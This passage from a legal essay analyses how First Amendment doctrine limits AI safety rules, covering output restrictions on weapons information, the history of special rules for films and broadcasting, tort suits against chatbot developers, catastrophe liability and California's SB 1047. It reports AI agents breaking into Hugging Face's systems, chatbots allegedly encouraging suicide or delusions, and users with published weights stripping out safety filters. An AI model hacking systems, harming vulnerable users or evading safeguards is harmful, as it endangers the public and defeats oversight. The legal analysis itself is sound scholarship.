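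A company might now let its model discuss tear gas while a separate filter blocks anything about nerve agents. The model's answer about tear gas is then weak evidence of whether the filter would stop a request for VX, a nerve agent. The developer could argue, as the challengers did in *Ashcroft*, that a good filter protects the public with less restriction on speech.

But these layers have not solved the problem Salib describes. They make misuse harder, but nobody has shown they can stop every determined user. They also offer little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, because people who run their own copies can leave out the outside filter and retrain the model. A margin of safety is therefore easier to defend for models with published weights than for models a company runs on its own computers.

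A developer could also suggest measures that restrict no speech. The 2023 chatbot experiment suggested that some DNA suppliers might not check their orders, so the state could require checks. It could also control the ingredients of chemical weapons. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to prove that these measures were not enough, perhaps because attackers could buy from suppliers abroad.

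The developer might then ask why the state restricts chatbots but leaves the same chemistry in libraries. In *Brown*, the Court doubted California's reasons partly because the state had singled out video games and ignored other violent entertainment. The state could reply that a chatbot, unlike a textbook, will answer follow-up questions and help find a mistake in a failed procedure. It would have to show that this help matters, and the Hong trial makes that harder to show for novices using older models.

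### A narrow and a broad duty 3

The narrow version of duty 3 requires developers to take reasonable precautions against giving the public a workable method for making or spreading weapons on a short list, limited to chemical and biological agents that could kill thousands of people. The broad version adds a margin of safety by forbidding any answer that would help someone make a dangerous microbe or a toxic substance, including tear gas and rat poison.

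**The narrow version would probably pass intermediate scrutiny.** The government's interest is clearly important, and the law leaves people free to discuss chemistry, disease and weapons policy. The evidence about novices is disputed, but under *TikTok* a legislature may act before the harm occurs. A state would receive less deference than Congress did there, and *McCraw* suggests that the state should file the best evidence it has. The state would still have the advantage because it would not have to prove that it chose the least restrictive approach.

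Under strict scrutiny, the narrow version would be a close case. *Holder* shows that a speech restriction meant to prevent terrorism can survive, and these answers are closer to an attack than lessons in international law are. If Congress enacted the rule with a strong record from federal security agencies, it would probably have slightly better than even odds. A state's rule would probably have slightly worse than even odds, because a judge could treat the Hong trial as the kind of ambiguous proof that the Court found insufficient to uphold California's law in *Brown*. A trial showing that a current model substantially helped people with dangerous laboratory work would improve either government's chances.

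**The broad version would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny.** Most of what it forbids, such as a chatbot discussing rat poison, could not cause a catastrophe, so even a judge convinced that AI could cause a pandemic would have trouble justifying it. The state could instead use better filters, direct tests for the listed weapons and controls on materials.

**The broad version would more likely fail than pass intermediate scrutiny.** It restricts a lot of harmless speech, and a court would ask whether the state had tried narrower rules first. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), Massachusetts had made it a crime, with a few exceptions, to stand within 35 feet of the entrance to an abortion clinic. The state wanted to prevent obstruction and harassment, but the law also kept away people who hoped to talk quietly with patients. The Supreme Court struck it down under intermediate scrutiny because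 the state had not seriously tried narrower measures, such as prosecuting people who blocked the entrance.

The state's best reply would come from *TikTok*, where, as Valeska recounts, the Court distinguished *McCullen* by saying that the government had not ignored less restrictive approaches "already proven effective." No safeguard has yet proved fully effective against people determined to misuse a model, so a judge might allow some margin. The state would still need to show that each part of that margin made a catastrophe less likely.

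The government could improve a rule's chances of surviving scrutiny by treating a model's answers about tear gas only as a warning during testing. A developer whose model gave such an answer would have to test it more thoroughly for the weapons the rule lists, but would face no penalty for the answer itself. A penalty would encourage the developer to make its model refuse questions about toxic chemicals from everyone, including a farmer who wants to know what is in his rat poison.

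## Whether AI could get its own First Amendment rules

Duty 3 would be hard to defend because courts would judge it by the tests they apply to books and newspapers. The Supreme Court has not always used those tests for newer media. It once left films almost unprotected, and it still gives radio and television stations less protection than newspapers. If it also gave AI less protection, a state could defend both duty 3 and the approval process in duty 2 much more easily.

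### Film

In 1913 Ohio created a board of censors that could approve only films of a "moral, educational or amusing and harmless character." A film distributor sued, but in *Mutual Film Corp. v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the state. It said showing films was a business run for profit, like a circus, and not part of the press. It also thought films could do more harm than other entertainment because they were so attractive. The distributor had to rely mainly on Ohio's own constitution, since the Court did not yet apply the First Amendment to the states.

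The Court reversed itself 37 years later in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), holding that the First Amendment protects films. New York had withdrawn the licence for the Italian film *The Miracle* because officials found it "sacrilegious." The Court reasoned that newspapers are protected even though they also make money, and that films' influence on their audiences shows they are an important way of communicating ideas. It accepted that each medium may raise its own problems, and states could still license films if they followed the procedures later set out in *Freedman*.

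### Broadcasting and cable

Special rules for radio had a physical basis. Two stations using the same frequency in the same area drown each other out, and by the mid-1920s interference was making many broadcasts hard to hear. Congress responded by requiring licences. More people wanted frequencies than could have them, so the government had to choose who got one.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, later required them to cover public issues fairly and to offer people they attacked time to reply. In 1964 a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a preacher's attack on Fred Cook, who had written a book criticising the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. The station refused to give Cook free time to reply, and the FCC ordered it to do so. The Supreme Court upheld the order in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). It reasoned that a licence holder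 uses a frequency others cannot use, so the public's right to hear different views comes before the broadcaster's preferences. Five years later, in *Tornillo*, the Court struck down a similar right of reply in newspapers.

*FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978) added a second reason. At two in the afternoon, a New York station had played George Carlin's comic monologue about swear words, and a man complained that he had heard it in the car with his young son. By five votes to four, the Court let the FCC penalise such broadcasts. It said that radio comes into homes without warning and that children too young to read can understand it. In 1989 the Court refused to extend this reasoning to recorded sexual messages that people dialled and paid to hear.

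Cable television got a narrower exception. A 1992 law required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), the Court declined to apply *Red Lion* because cable channels do not interfere with one another, and it said that market failure alone did not justify the broadcast rules. But a cable company controlled the line into a subscriber's home and could block any channel, which gave Congress a reason to single out cable companies. The Court chose intermediate scrutiny because the law did not depend on what the stations said. After collecting more evidence, the government won in 1997, again by five votes to four. When Congress restricted sexually explicit cable channels, however, the Court applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down.

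### The internet and the conditions for special rules

In 1996 Congress made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online, and the government cited *Pacifica* to defend the law. The Court struck down the main provisions in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). It explained that broadcasting had long been extensively regulated, had few frequencies when it began, and was invasive, and that none of this was true of the internet. Almost anyone could publish online, and users seldom came across sexual material by accident. The Court later refused to make special rules for video games as well, in *Brown*.

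These cases suggest that a government must identify a fact about how the medium works and connect that fact to the rule it wants. Novelty and influence have not been enough since at least *Burstyn*. Scarce frequencies supported rules about sharing airtime, and control of the cable line supported rules about which stations could reach viewers, but neither would have supported a ban on explaining chemistry. A state that wants special treatment for duty 3 therefore has to find a feature of AI that justifies barring a chatbot from giving information that a book may legally contain.

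### Whether AI meets the conditions

**Scarcity.** Few organisations can afford the computing power to train a frontier model. But unlike broadcasts on the same frequency, training runs do not interfere with each other, so the government does not need to decide who may train. Printing presses and newsprint are also expensive, and newspapers still have full First Amendment protection. The scarcity of chips might lead a state to distribute computing power more widely, but it is not a reason to restrict what models say about nerve agents.

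In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) object to letting the leaders of a few companies decide what tools used in nearly every profession may produce. They note that the *New York Times* had 11.4 million subscribers, while OpenAI's chatbot had 15.5 million paying subscribers in 2024. OpenAI had also claimed that its models produced 100 billion words a day, far more than any newspaper.

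Florida made a similar argument about newspaper ownership in *Tornillo* and lost. *Turner*, a case about cable television, helps the state more, but cable subscribers could not easily get a blocked channel another way, whereas someone dissatisfied with one chatbot can open another. If a single company came to control access to AI, *Turner* would best support a content-neutral rule requiring the company to serve competitors or customers on equal terms. Alex Abdo, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, prefers to deal with concentration through competition policy. In the National Constitution Center's *Can Texas and Florida Ban Viewpoint Discrimination on Social Media Platforms?* (2024), he argued for more and smaller platforms that work with one another.

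A chatbot can adapt its arguments to persuade each person, which no film could do. But people usually start the conversation themselves, like the callers in the 1989 telephone case, which weakens any comparison a state might draw with the intrusive broadcast in *Pacifica*. A system that called people uninvited, or spoke from a toy in a child's bedroom, would be closer to that broadcast.

Barthold thinks AI deserves protection however persuasive it becomes. If it is an ordinary technology, he argues, ordinary rules are enough, and if it produces powerful new ideas, Americans should be free to consider them, as they were with Marxism. He dismisses as speculative the possibility that a superhuman AI will set out to manipulate or harm people. The break-in at Hugging Face makes harm from AI agents less speculative, but those agents hacked computers, which did not require persuading the public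 of anything. Similarly, a method for making a nerve agent is dangerous because it works, whether or not the text is persuasive.

AI's ability to act as well as speak explains much better why it might need its own safety rules. An AI agent might shut down a power station, which a book cannot do. But courts can already treat the agent's commands as conduct rather than speech, so a state does not need new First Amendment rules to punish a break-in.

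An AI agent that speaks without detailed instructions is harder to classify. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* imagines an inventor who tells an AI system to defeat every politician who wants to regulate AI. The system chooses the targets, writes the messages and decides where to post them. A state then bans autonomous electioneering. The essay discusses whether courts could borrow the Copyright Office's approach of looking for a human contribution to a work. That would give the inventor a weaker free-speech claim than someone who wrote or edited the messages. However, copyright law determines who owns a work, while a court hearing a free-speech case must also consider voters who want to read the messages.

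### The missing author

AI differs most clearly from earlier media in that its output has no human author. Films, broadcasts and websites all carried things that people had made. Before ChatGPT existed, Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig argued in *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants* (2021) that the First Amendment should not cover the speech of sufficiently sophisticated systems. He calls a system a replicant if it makes meaningful choices whose details nobody could plausibly have attributed to a human beforehand.

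His rule would still limit the government. In a passage that Atkinson and colleagues quote, he says a state could not ban automated targeting of political advertisements for Republicans while allowing it for Democrats. He relies on the 1992 decision about St. Paul's "fighting words" ordinance. Under his rule, a state could ban all chatbots from explaining nerve agents, but it could not apply that ban only to chatbots that criticised the governor.

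Atkinson and colleagues reach a similar result from an almost opposite description of the technology. Lessig's replicants make their own intentional choices, whereas Atkinson and colleagues say that today's models have no intentions, so their outputs are no more speech than paint spilled on paper. If a person later uses the output to say something, as a protester might use a scrap of black cloth for an armband, the First Amendment protects that use.

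They support this with a long list of things models cannot do, including making significant innovations. A constitutional rule based on such a list could go out of date with the next model. Their argument is stronger where it depends only on the lack of a human author. In another version of that argument, Austin and Levy (2025) say that a machine-learning system's output is not its programmers' speech, because speakers have always known what they were saying and programmers can never be certain what the system will produce.

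Other scholars find more human expression in these systems. An article described in Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms* cites TikTok's recommendation system, which gives a video one point for a "like", three for a share and five when someone watches it again. People chose those numbers to express what they valued. A chatbot's developers also choose which answers to reward in training, though they do not choose the particular sentence a user reads.

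These arguments about authorship don't settle whether listeners have a right to receive AI output. Atkinson and colleagues answer that if nobody has spoken, there is nothing to listen to, and that nobody has a free-speech right to hear a parrot. But people do consult AI about medicine and politics. Atkinson and colleagues also accept that restricting outputs could affect what users later say. They therefore reject rational basis review as too easy for the government to satisfy and propose a weak form of intermediate scrutiny.

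### The case against special rules

Barthold calls *Red Lion* "a stain" on the Court's free-speech decisions. He thinks the scarcity argument was wrong in 1969 and has weakened since. He also thinks *Tornillo* ended the Court's brief interest in making private media carry other people's views. In his account, the alarm about AI follows earlier alarms about cheap novels, films, comic books and video games, and judges who give in to it will look foolish later.

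The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, makes a related argument in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, though without discussing *Red Lion*. It argues that First Amendment doctrine "does not reset itself after each technological advance." Fraud, defamation and speech that forms part of a crime remain illegal when someone uses AI, so FIRE wants existing laws enforced before legislators write new ones. This argument is persuasive when a person uses AI to commit a familiar offence, but it is less help with duty 3, which is meant to stop a dangerous answer before anyone uses it to commit a crime.

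The Court's recent decisions favour opponents of special rules for AI. In *Moody* the majority said that the basic principles of the First Amendment do not change with technology. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2009 that he doubted both *Red Lion* and *Pacifica*, though the Court has overruled neither. Supporters of special rules can still point out that the *Moody* majority did not decide how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and that Justice Barrett raised a question about language models in the same case. Still, the Court seems more likely to find that a particular output lacks protection than to create separate rules for AI.

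### What special rules would change for safety law

Broadcast-style rules would help duty 2 most. The FCC grants licences according to the "public interest, convenience, and necessity," a standard as vague as the one that failed in *Lakewood*. Under similar rules for AI, a state office might be able to withhold approval until it was satisfied that a model was "reasonably safe." Without such rules, that version of duty 2 would fail if releasing a model is speech.

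Duty 3 would also have a better chance. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters of California* (1984), the Court said that a content-based restriction on broadcasters must be narrowly tailored to a substantial interest, which is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny. The narrow version would probably pass, but the broad version, which covers tear gas and rat poison, might not. The test is still demanding, and the Court used it in that case to strike down a ban on editorials by public stations that received federal grants. The weak test that Atkinson and colleagues propose might save the broad version, but they do not explain it in enough detail to be sure.

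A state can use *Turner* for one argument even if courts create no separate First Amendment rules for AI. If a developer challenged the registration duty by comparing it to Minnesota's ink tax, the state could answer that *Turner* allows a content-neutral law to single out part of the media because of a special characteristic. The ability of the largest models to carry out cyber-attacks is such a characteristic, and registration responds to it directly.

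### The political risk

The broadcast rules that made licensing easier also gave officials influence over political coverage. *Red Lion* arose from a party campaign. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, later reported that Democrats had encouraged complaints under the fairness rules to pressure right-wing stations. The FCC stopped enforcing its general fairness rule in 1987, but stations still need licences.

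Barthold argues that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has used his powers to intimidate television networks over their late-night programmes, and that those powers exist only because of *Red Lion*. In March 2026 Carr also threatened broadcasters' licences over negative coverage of the war in Iran. He could worry a network without revoking its licence, because the network would need to renew it.

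An office that approved AI models could put the same pressure on a developer whose chatbot gave an unflattering account of the governor's record. Atkinson and colleagues think other parts of the Constitution, such as the guarantee of due process, would restrain a government that tried to silence particular ideas. But due process would offer limited protection, because courts usually apply rational basis review when a company uses it to challenge economic regulation.

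Lessig's neutrality rule would offer more protection, since a court could strike down an openly partisan restriction. But an official who delays a model for political reasons will cite safety concerns. To show the political motive, a developer would need published criteria, a deadline and judicial review, which are much the same safeguards that *Freedman* and *Lakewood* already require.

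## Tort liability and its limits under speech doctrine

Duty 5 of the example statute makes developers pay damages for harm caused by unreasonable design. No office has to approve a model before release, so no official can delay one because it criticised the governor. The developer defends its design choices later, before a jury that has seen what the model did. This avoids the main objection to duty 2. The duty also resembles ordinary tort law, under which injured people sue car makers and landlords without raising any question about speech. But the threat of damages can silence a speaker as effectively as a fine, and the Supreme Court treats an award of damages as state action.

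### Why a private lawsuit counts as government action

In 1960, the *New York Times* printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. that contained some errors about the police in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner responsible for the police, sued for libel, and a jury awarded him $500,000. Alabama's highest court ruled that the First Amendment did not apply to a dispute between private parties. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court held that it did apply, because Alabama's courts had enforced a state rule of law. The Court noted that the award was a thousand times the largest fine under the state's criminal libel statute.

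*Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) limited liability for a different tort, the intentional infliction of emotional distress. Members of a Kansas church had picketed near a Marine's funeral with signs thanking God for dead soldiers. A jury awarded the Marine's father $10.9 million, partly for that tort, and the trial judge reduced this to $5 million. An appeals court threw out the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed by eight votes to one because the signs addressed public issues and the picketers stood on public land. The Court also feared that jurors deciding whether speech was "outrageous" would punish speech they disliked.

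Jurors applying the words "unreasonable design" might impose liability only because they objected to what a model had said. However, *Snyder v. Phelps* protected speech on matters of public concern, and the Court called its holding narrow. A chatbot's private conversation with a teenager has little in common with the picket signs about the nation's morals in *Snyder*, so a judge could follow that decision and still let a jury hear a claim about the conversation.

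### The steps of a claim

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, and the company had closed it without telling the police. She then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not discover until after the shooting. Relatives, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have brought 41 suits in a federal court in California. In November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them, disputing nearly every step of the claim and also invoking the First Amendment (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026).

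The plaintiffs in the Canadian shooting suits must first show that OpenAI owed a duty of care to people who had never used ChatGPT. One plaintiff relied on a California rule that requires psychotherapists to protect others from a patient's credible threats. OpenAI replied that it should not be held to the same standard (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). Defendants can also raise a speech defence on the question of duty, because courts have been reluctant to hold publishers responsible for what readers do.

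The plaintiff must also prove negligence or a defect. Negligence requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care. Strict product liability requires proof that the product was defective, and the company's care may be no defence. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a "dynamic online service" rather than a product, which would defeat a strict product liability claim. It can also argue that a jury is not allowed to find a design unreasonable just because the model expressed something harmful.

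The plaintiffs must also prove causation. According to Infobae, OpenAI argues that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* notes that causation is also difficult to prove in suicide cases, because many things contribute to a suicide. It also argues that if outputs are protected speech, most negligence claims will fail unless the plaintiff meets the *Brandenburg* incitement test. An attack that came months after the chatbot's advice would not be imminent enough to meet that test.

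Even a plaintiff who proves all this may recover only some of her losses. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), white merchants in Mississippi had won more than $1.25 million for business lost during a civil-rights boycott. The Supreme Court held that they could recover losses caused by violence but not those caused by peaceful persuasion. A court might similarly let the Tumbler Ridge families recover for a failure to act on a warning, but not for anything ChatGPT said. Separating the two would be hard, because a single death may have resulted from both.

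### The mushroom guide

Two people who gathered wild mushrooms relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which were safe. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, which had neither written nor edited it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher. It held that product liability covers physical things, such as a book's paper and binding, but not the ideas in the book, and that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. The court worried that liability would discourage writers. Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* quotes the court asking whether anyone would risk writing about how to cut trees or keep bees.

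But the court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products after pilots relied on them and crashed. It compared a chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book on how to use a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product if it failed to do what it was designed to do.

A chatbot resembles both a guidebook and an instrument. Someone who photographs a mushroom and asks a chatbot whether it is edible gets an answer in words, like the reader of a guide, but she also expects a reliable result for the object in front of her, much as a pilot does from an instrument. Lawyers suing AI companies therefore try to have chatbots treated like the compass in *Winter* by attacking the system's design and avoiding, where they can, complaints about its ideas.

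### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known attempt began after a 14-year-old in Florida died by suicide in February 2024. He had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and provided its cloud services. Courthouse News lists claims of wrongful death, negligence, product liability and unfair business practices.

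The company argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. It cited cases in which plaintiffs blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons and Dragons. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* agrees that many precedents support this defence, and that courts have often dismissed such claims before hearing any evidence.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. As the Free Speech Center reported, she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage." She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model were speech, or why cases about other media applied. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had urged her to wait for a factual record before deciding.

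Conway ruled that Garcia could bring product claims over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not over ideas expressed within it. She also found that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

A company that loses such a motion has no automatic right to an immediate appeal, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, and *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The case settled in January 2026, before Conway had to decide whether users' right to hear the chatbot would defeat the claims and before a jury could consider whether an age check would have saved the boy's life.

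### Whether design can be separated from content

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), the law professor Eric Goldman called Conway's distinction illusory. He argued that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that its design is part of the developer's expression. He also thought an app could not be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment prevented the government from requiring them online. The Supreme Court weakened this argument a month later in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, though only for sexually explicit material.

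Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, also rejects labeling the claim in *Garcia* as one about design. In *Corley*, the court upheld a limit on code because of what the code did when it ran. Lyons thinks *Garcia* is closer to *Snyder*, because the mother claimed that the chatbot's words had caused her son's death. He would therefore apply strict scrutiny and expects such claims would usually fail.

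This argument is persuasive when the alleged defect is a tendency to say certain things. If a plaintiff complains that a model agrees too readily with deluded users, a jury would have to read the conversations and decide what the model should have said, even though the complaint sounds like one about engineering. A missing filter for nerve-agent instructions raises the same problem. The filter is software, but its absence is a defect only if some answers ought to be blocked.

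Other claims depend much less on the model's words. *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes a suit in which a woman alleges that OpenAI's automated system closed her former boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She says an employee restored it the next day, even though his chats named people he was stalking. If so, a jury could find that restoring the account was careless even if all of ChatGPT's answers were harmless. The man's messages would be evidence of what the company knew, and *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* allows courts to use speech as evidence.

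The main Tumbler Ridge claim is similar, since it concerns OpenAI's failure to tell the police about a user it had flagged. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the plaintiffs say the company's investigators recommended reporting the user and its global affairs team overruled them. OpenAI disputes this account. A legal duty to report would raise its own speech problem, because it would compel the company to speak and might make people afraid to discuss violence with a chatbot.

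The distinction between design and content works best for AI agents. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network because its developer failed to isolate it during a test, a court can identify the failure without judging any message. A claim under duty 5 would then resemble one against a company whose truck had faulty brakes. Courts can therefore distinguish design from content in some cases, but a plaintiff can't avoid speech protection just by calling her claim a design claim.

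### The suits pending in late 2026

California's courts have grouped many of the claims against OpenAI in one proceeding, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) described the first 12 in June, including one over the death of a 16-year-old named Raine. By 1 December the proceeding had 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families mostly allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

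In Florida, victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and their families have sued OpenAI in federal court. A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack argued in October that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). On 25 November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a group of amended suits. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, the judge set a hearing for 17 December on whether the cases belong in British Columbia, so she may never reach the speech defence. None of these courts appears to have ruled on that defence by the start of December.

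State governments have chosen a different theory. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The eight new suits mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa also makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

The deception claims largely avoid the dispute over whether a chatbot's outputs are speech, because they concern what OpenAI told its customers. Government may punish false advertising, and a court can judge a promise of safety without resolving that dispute. But this theory is limited as a means of safety regulation, because it does not reach a developer that makes no promises about safety.

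### The bookseller's shelves

Strict liability can also keep lawful speech from the public, the problem that decided *Smith v. California*, a case about booksellers who did not know what their books contained. The Supreme Court accepted that a state may hold a grocer liable for bad food he did not know about, because the public benefits if he becomes more careful. But a bookseller who becomes more careful will sell fewer lawful books, so his burden, in words that Barthold quotes, "would become the public's burden."

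A chatbot developer would have an even stronger reason to be cautious, because it earns very little from answering a question about cleaning chemicals but could owe millions if the answer helped someone poison a neighbour. The families suing in San Francisco would reply that *Smith* was a criminal obscenity case, whereas they are suing over their children's deaths. They could add that a developer can train and filter its model, while a bookseller can only read or remove what others have written.

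*Smith* still leaves room for duty 5. The Court did not hold that booksellers were immune or say exactly what a state must prove about their knowledge. A developer would be liable under duty 5 only if its design was unreasonable, so a careful developer would not have to pay for an answer it could not reasonably have prevented. The duty would be most likely to survive a constitutional challenge if the developer had known about the danger, for example because its own tests had produced the dangerous answer.

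Lyons would protect developers further. He accepts liability for outputs that courts already leave unprotected, including defamation, incitement and true threats, and he would apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral rules. He argues that any other tort claim based on a chatbot's message must satisfy strict scrutiny, even if the developer was careless. The liability that remains may be hard to establish. In the first defamation case over an AI output, a radio host sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. OpenAI won in May 2025, partly because he could not prove the required fault.

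His list of exceptions also omits the category that matters most for duty 5, speech that helps someone commit a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual that a contract killer had followed in murdering three people. The publisher had conceded for the sake of argument that it intended to help criminals. A developer that trained its model to refuse requests for help with crimes has no such intention, so *Rice* would help a plaintiff mainly against a company that sold a model for use in committing them.

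Even under strict scrutiny, a plaintiff injured in a chemical attack would have stronger evidence of harm than a state defending duty 3. California lost in *Brown* because it could not prove that video games caused harm. The plaintiff could show a real attack and, if the records survived, the conversation that preceded it. A broad verdict might still fail, because a developer cannot tell from the phrase "unreasonable design" which answers it must prevent.

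### Paying for a catastrophe

These cases leave someone who can sue and someone who can pay. Salib argues that effective safety rules must apply well before an output causes catastrophic harm, because such harm cannot be remedied afterwards. One reason is that a company that released the model behind a pandemic would be bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims. A defendant that cannot pay what it owes, which lawyers call "judgment-proof", has too little reason to be careful.

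Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion, and a flaw in its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so removing the flaw for $100 million is worth doing. But the developer cannot lose more than the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $1 million. A developer that considered only its legal liability would therefore leave the flaw in place.

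A developer worth $1 trillion would have an expected loss of $100 million, still only a tenth of the expected harm. A small laboratory that published its weights would have almost nothing to lose. Identifying the model afterwards might also be impossible, because a person running a private copy need not keep records.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed several changes to liability rules in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The most important one relies on punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the victim lost. When a system causes a smaller accident that the developer can pay for, Weil would have the court add an amount for the uninsurable catastrophe that the same conduct risked. He would drop the usual requirement that plaintiffs prove malice or recklessness to get punitive damages.

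In the example, suppose the flaw also has a 1 in 5 chance of causing a smaller incident that costs its victims $50 million. If the court added $5 billion in punitive damages for that incident, the developer's expected loss would rise by $1 billion, and a $100 million repair would be well worth the money. The method works only if the smaller incident is likely enough. If its chance were 1 in 20, the court would have to add $20 billion, twice what the developer has, to have the same effect.

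An award of that size would also be subject to constitutional limits unrelated to speech. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and this $5 billion award would be a hundred times the $50 million in compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil's method charges the developer for a risk to almost everyone outside the lawsuit.

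Speech doctrine could also block the smaller claim. If the incident was a break-in by an AI agent, a court would probably treat it as conduct, leaving a valid claim to support the punitive award. If a chatbot had explained how to make a toxin, the developer would argue that the answer was protected speech. A court that agreed would dismiss the case, and the developer would face no penalty until a pandemic caused more damage than it could pay for.

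Weil also favours strict liability for especially dangerous AI activities, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness in a technical field. This is much like the rule for companies that use explosives when it is applied to agents that act on their own, but strict liability for written answers is open to challenge under *Smith*.

His other main fix is compulsory liability insurance, which would make more money available for claims and give insurers a reason to demand safety tests. But no insurer could cover $10 trillion, and a developer barred from releasing its model because it could not buy the required policy would call the requirement a prior restraint. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a parade fee that an official could raise if he expected a hostile crowd, because the fee then depended on the marchers' message. The premium for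 a chatbot would also depend partly on what the chatbot was likely to say, although a private insurer would set it rather than a county official.

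## SB 1047 and the state frontier AI laws that followed

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included versions of most of the duties in the example statute. Critics argued that the bill violated the First Amendment, but no court ruled on this because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws on frontier AI that rely mainly on disclosure. Most of the objections to SB 1047 don't apply to these laws, but developers can instead object that the state is forcing them to speak.

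### What SB 1047 required

The bill went through ten major revisions. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, describes the bill midway through the debate, when it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The operations threshold was about ten times the computing power used to train any model at the time.

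The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

The duties followed the life of a model:

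1. Before training, the developer had to protect the model from theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to name the tests the developer would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would receive a copy.
2. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and add reasonable safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2028 it would also need a certificate of compliance from an auditor whom the Division had accredited.
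3. After release, the developer had to certify its compliance every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The state attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. For a model that cost $100 million to develop, excluding labour, the penalty could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. If the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, a judge could also order the developer to shut it down or delete its weights.

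The committee denied that the bill created a licensing regime. That was accurate for the first few years, when developers would not have needed an outsider's approval to release a model. The auditor's certificate required after that was closer to a licence. Private firms would have issued it, but the state would have chosen which firms could, and a developer could not lawfully have released a model without a certificate. If releasing a model is speech, a judge would have asked whether the auditors had clear standards and a deadline, as courts do with film censors and newspaper-rack permits.

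### The speech objections

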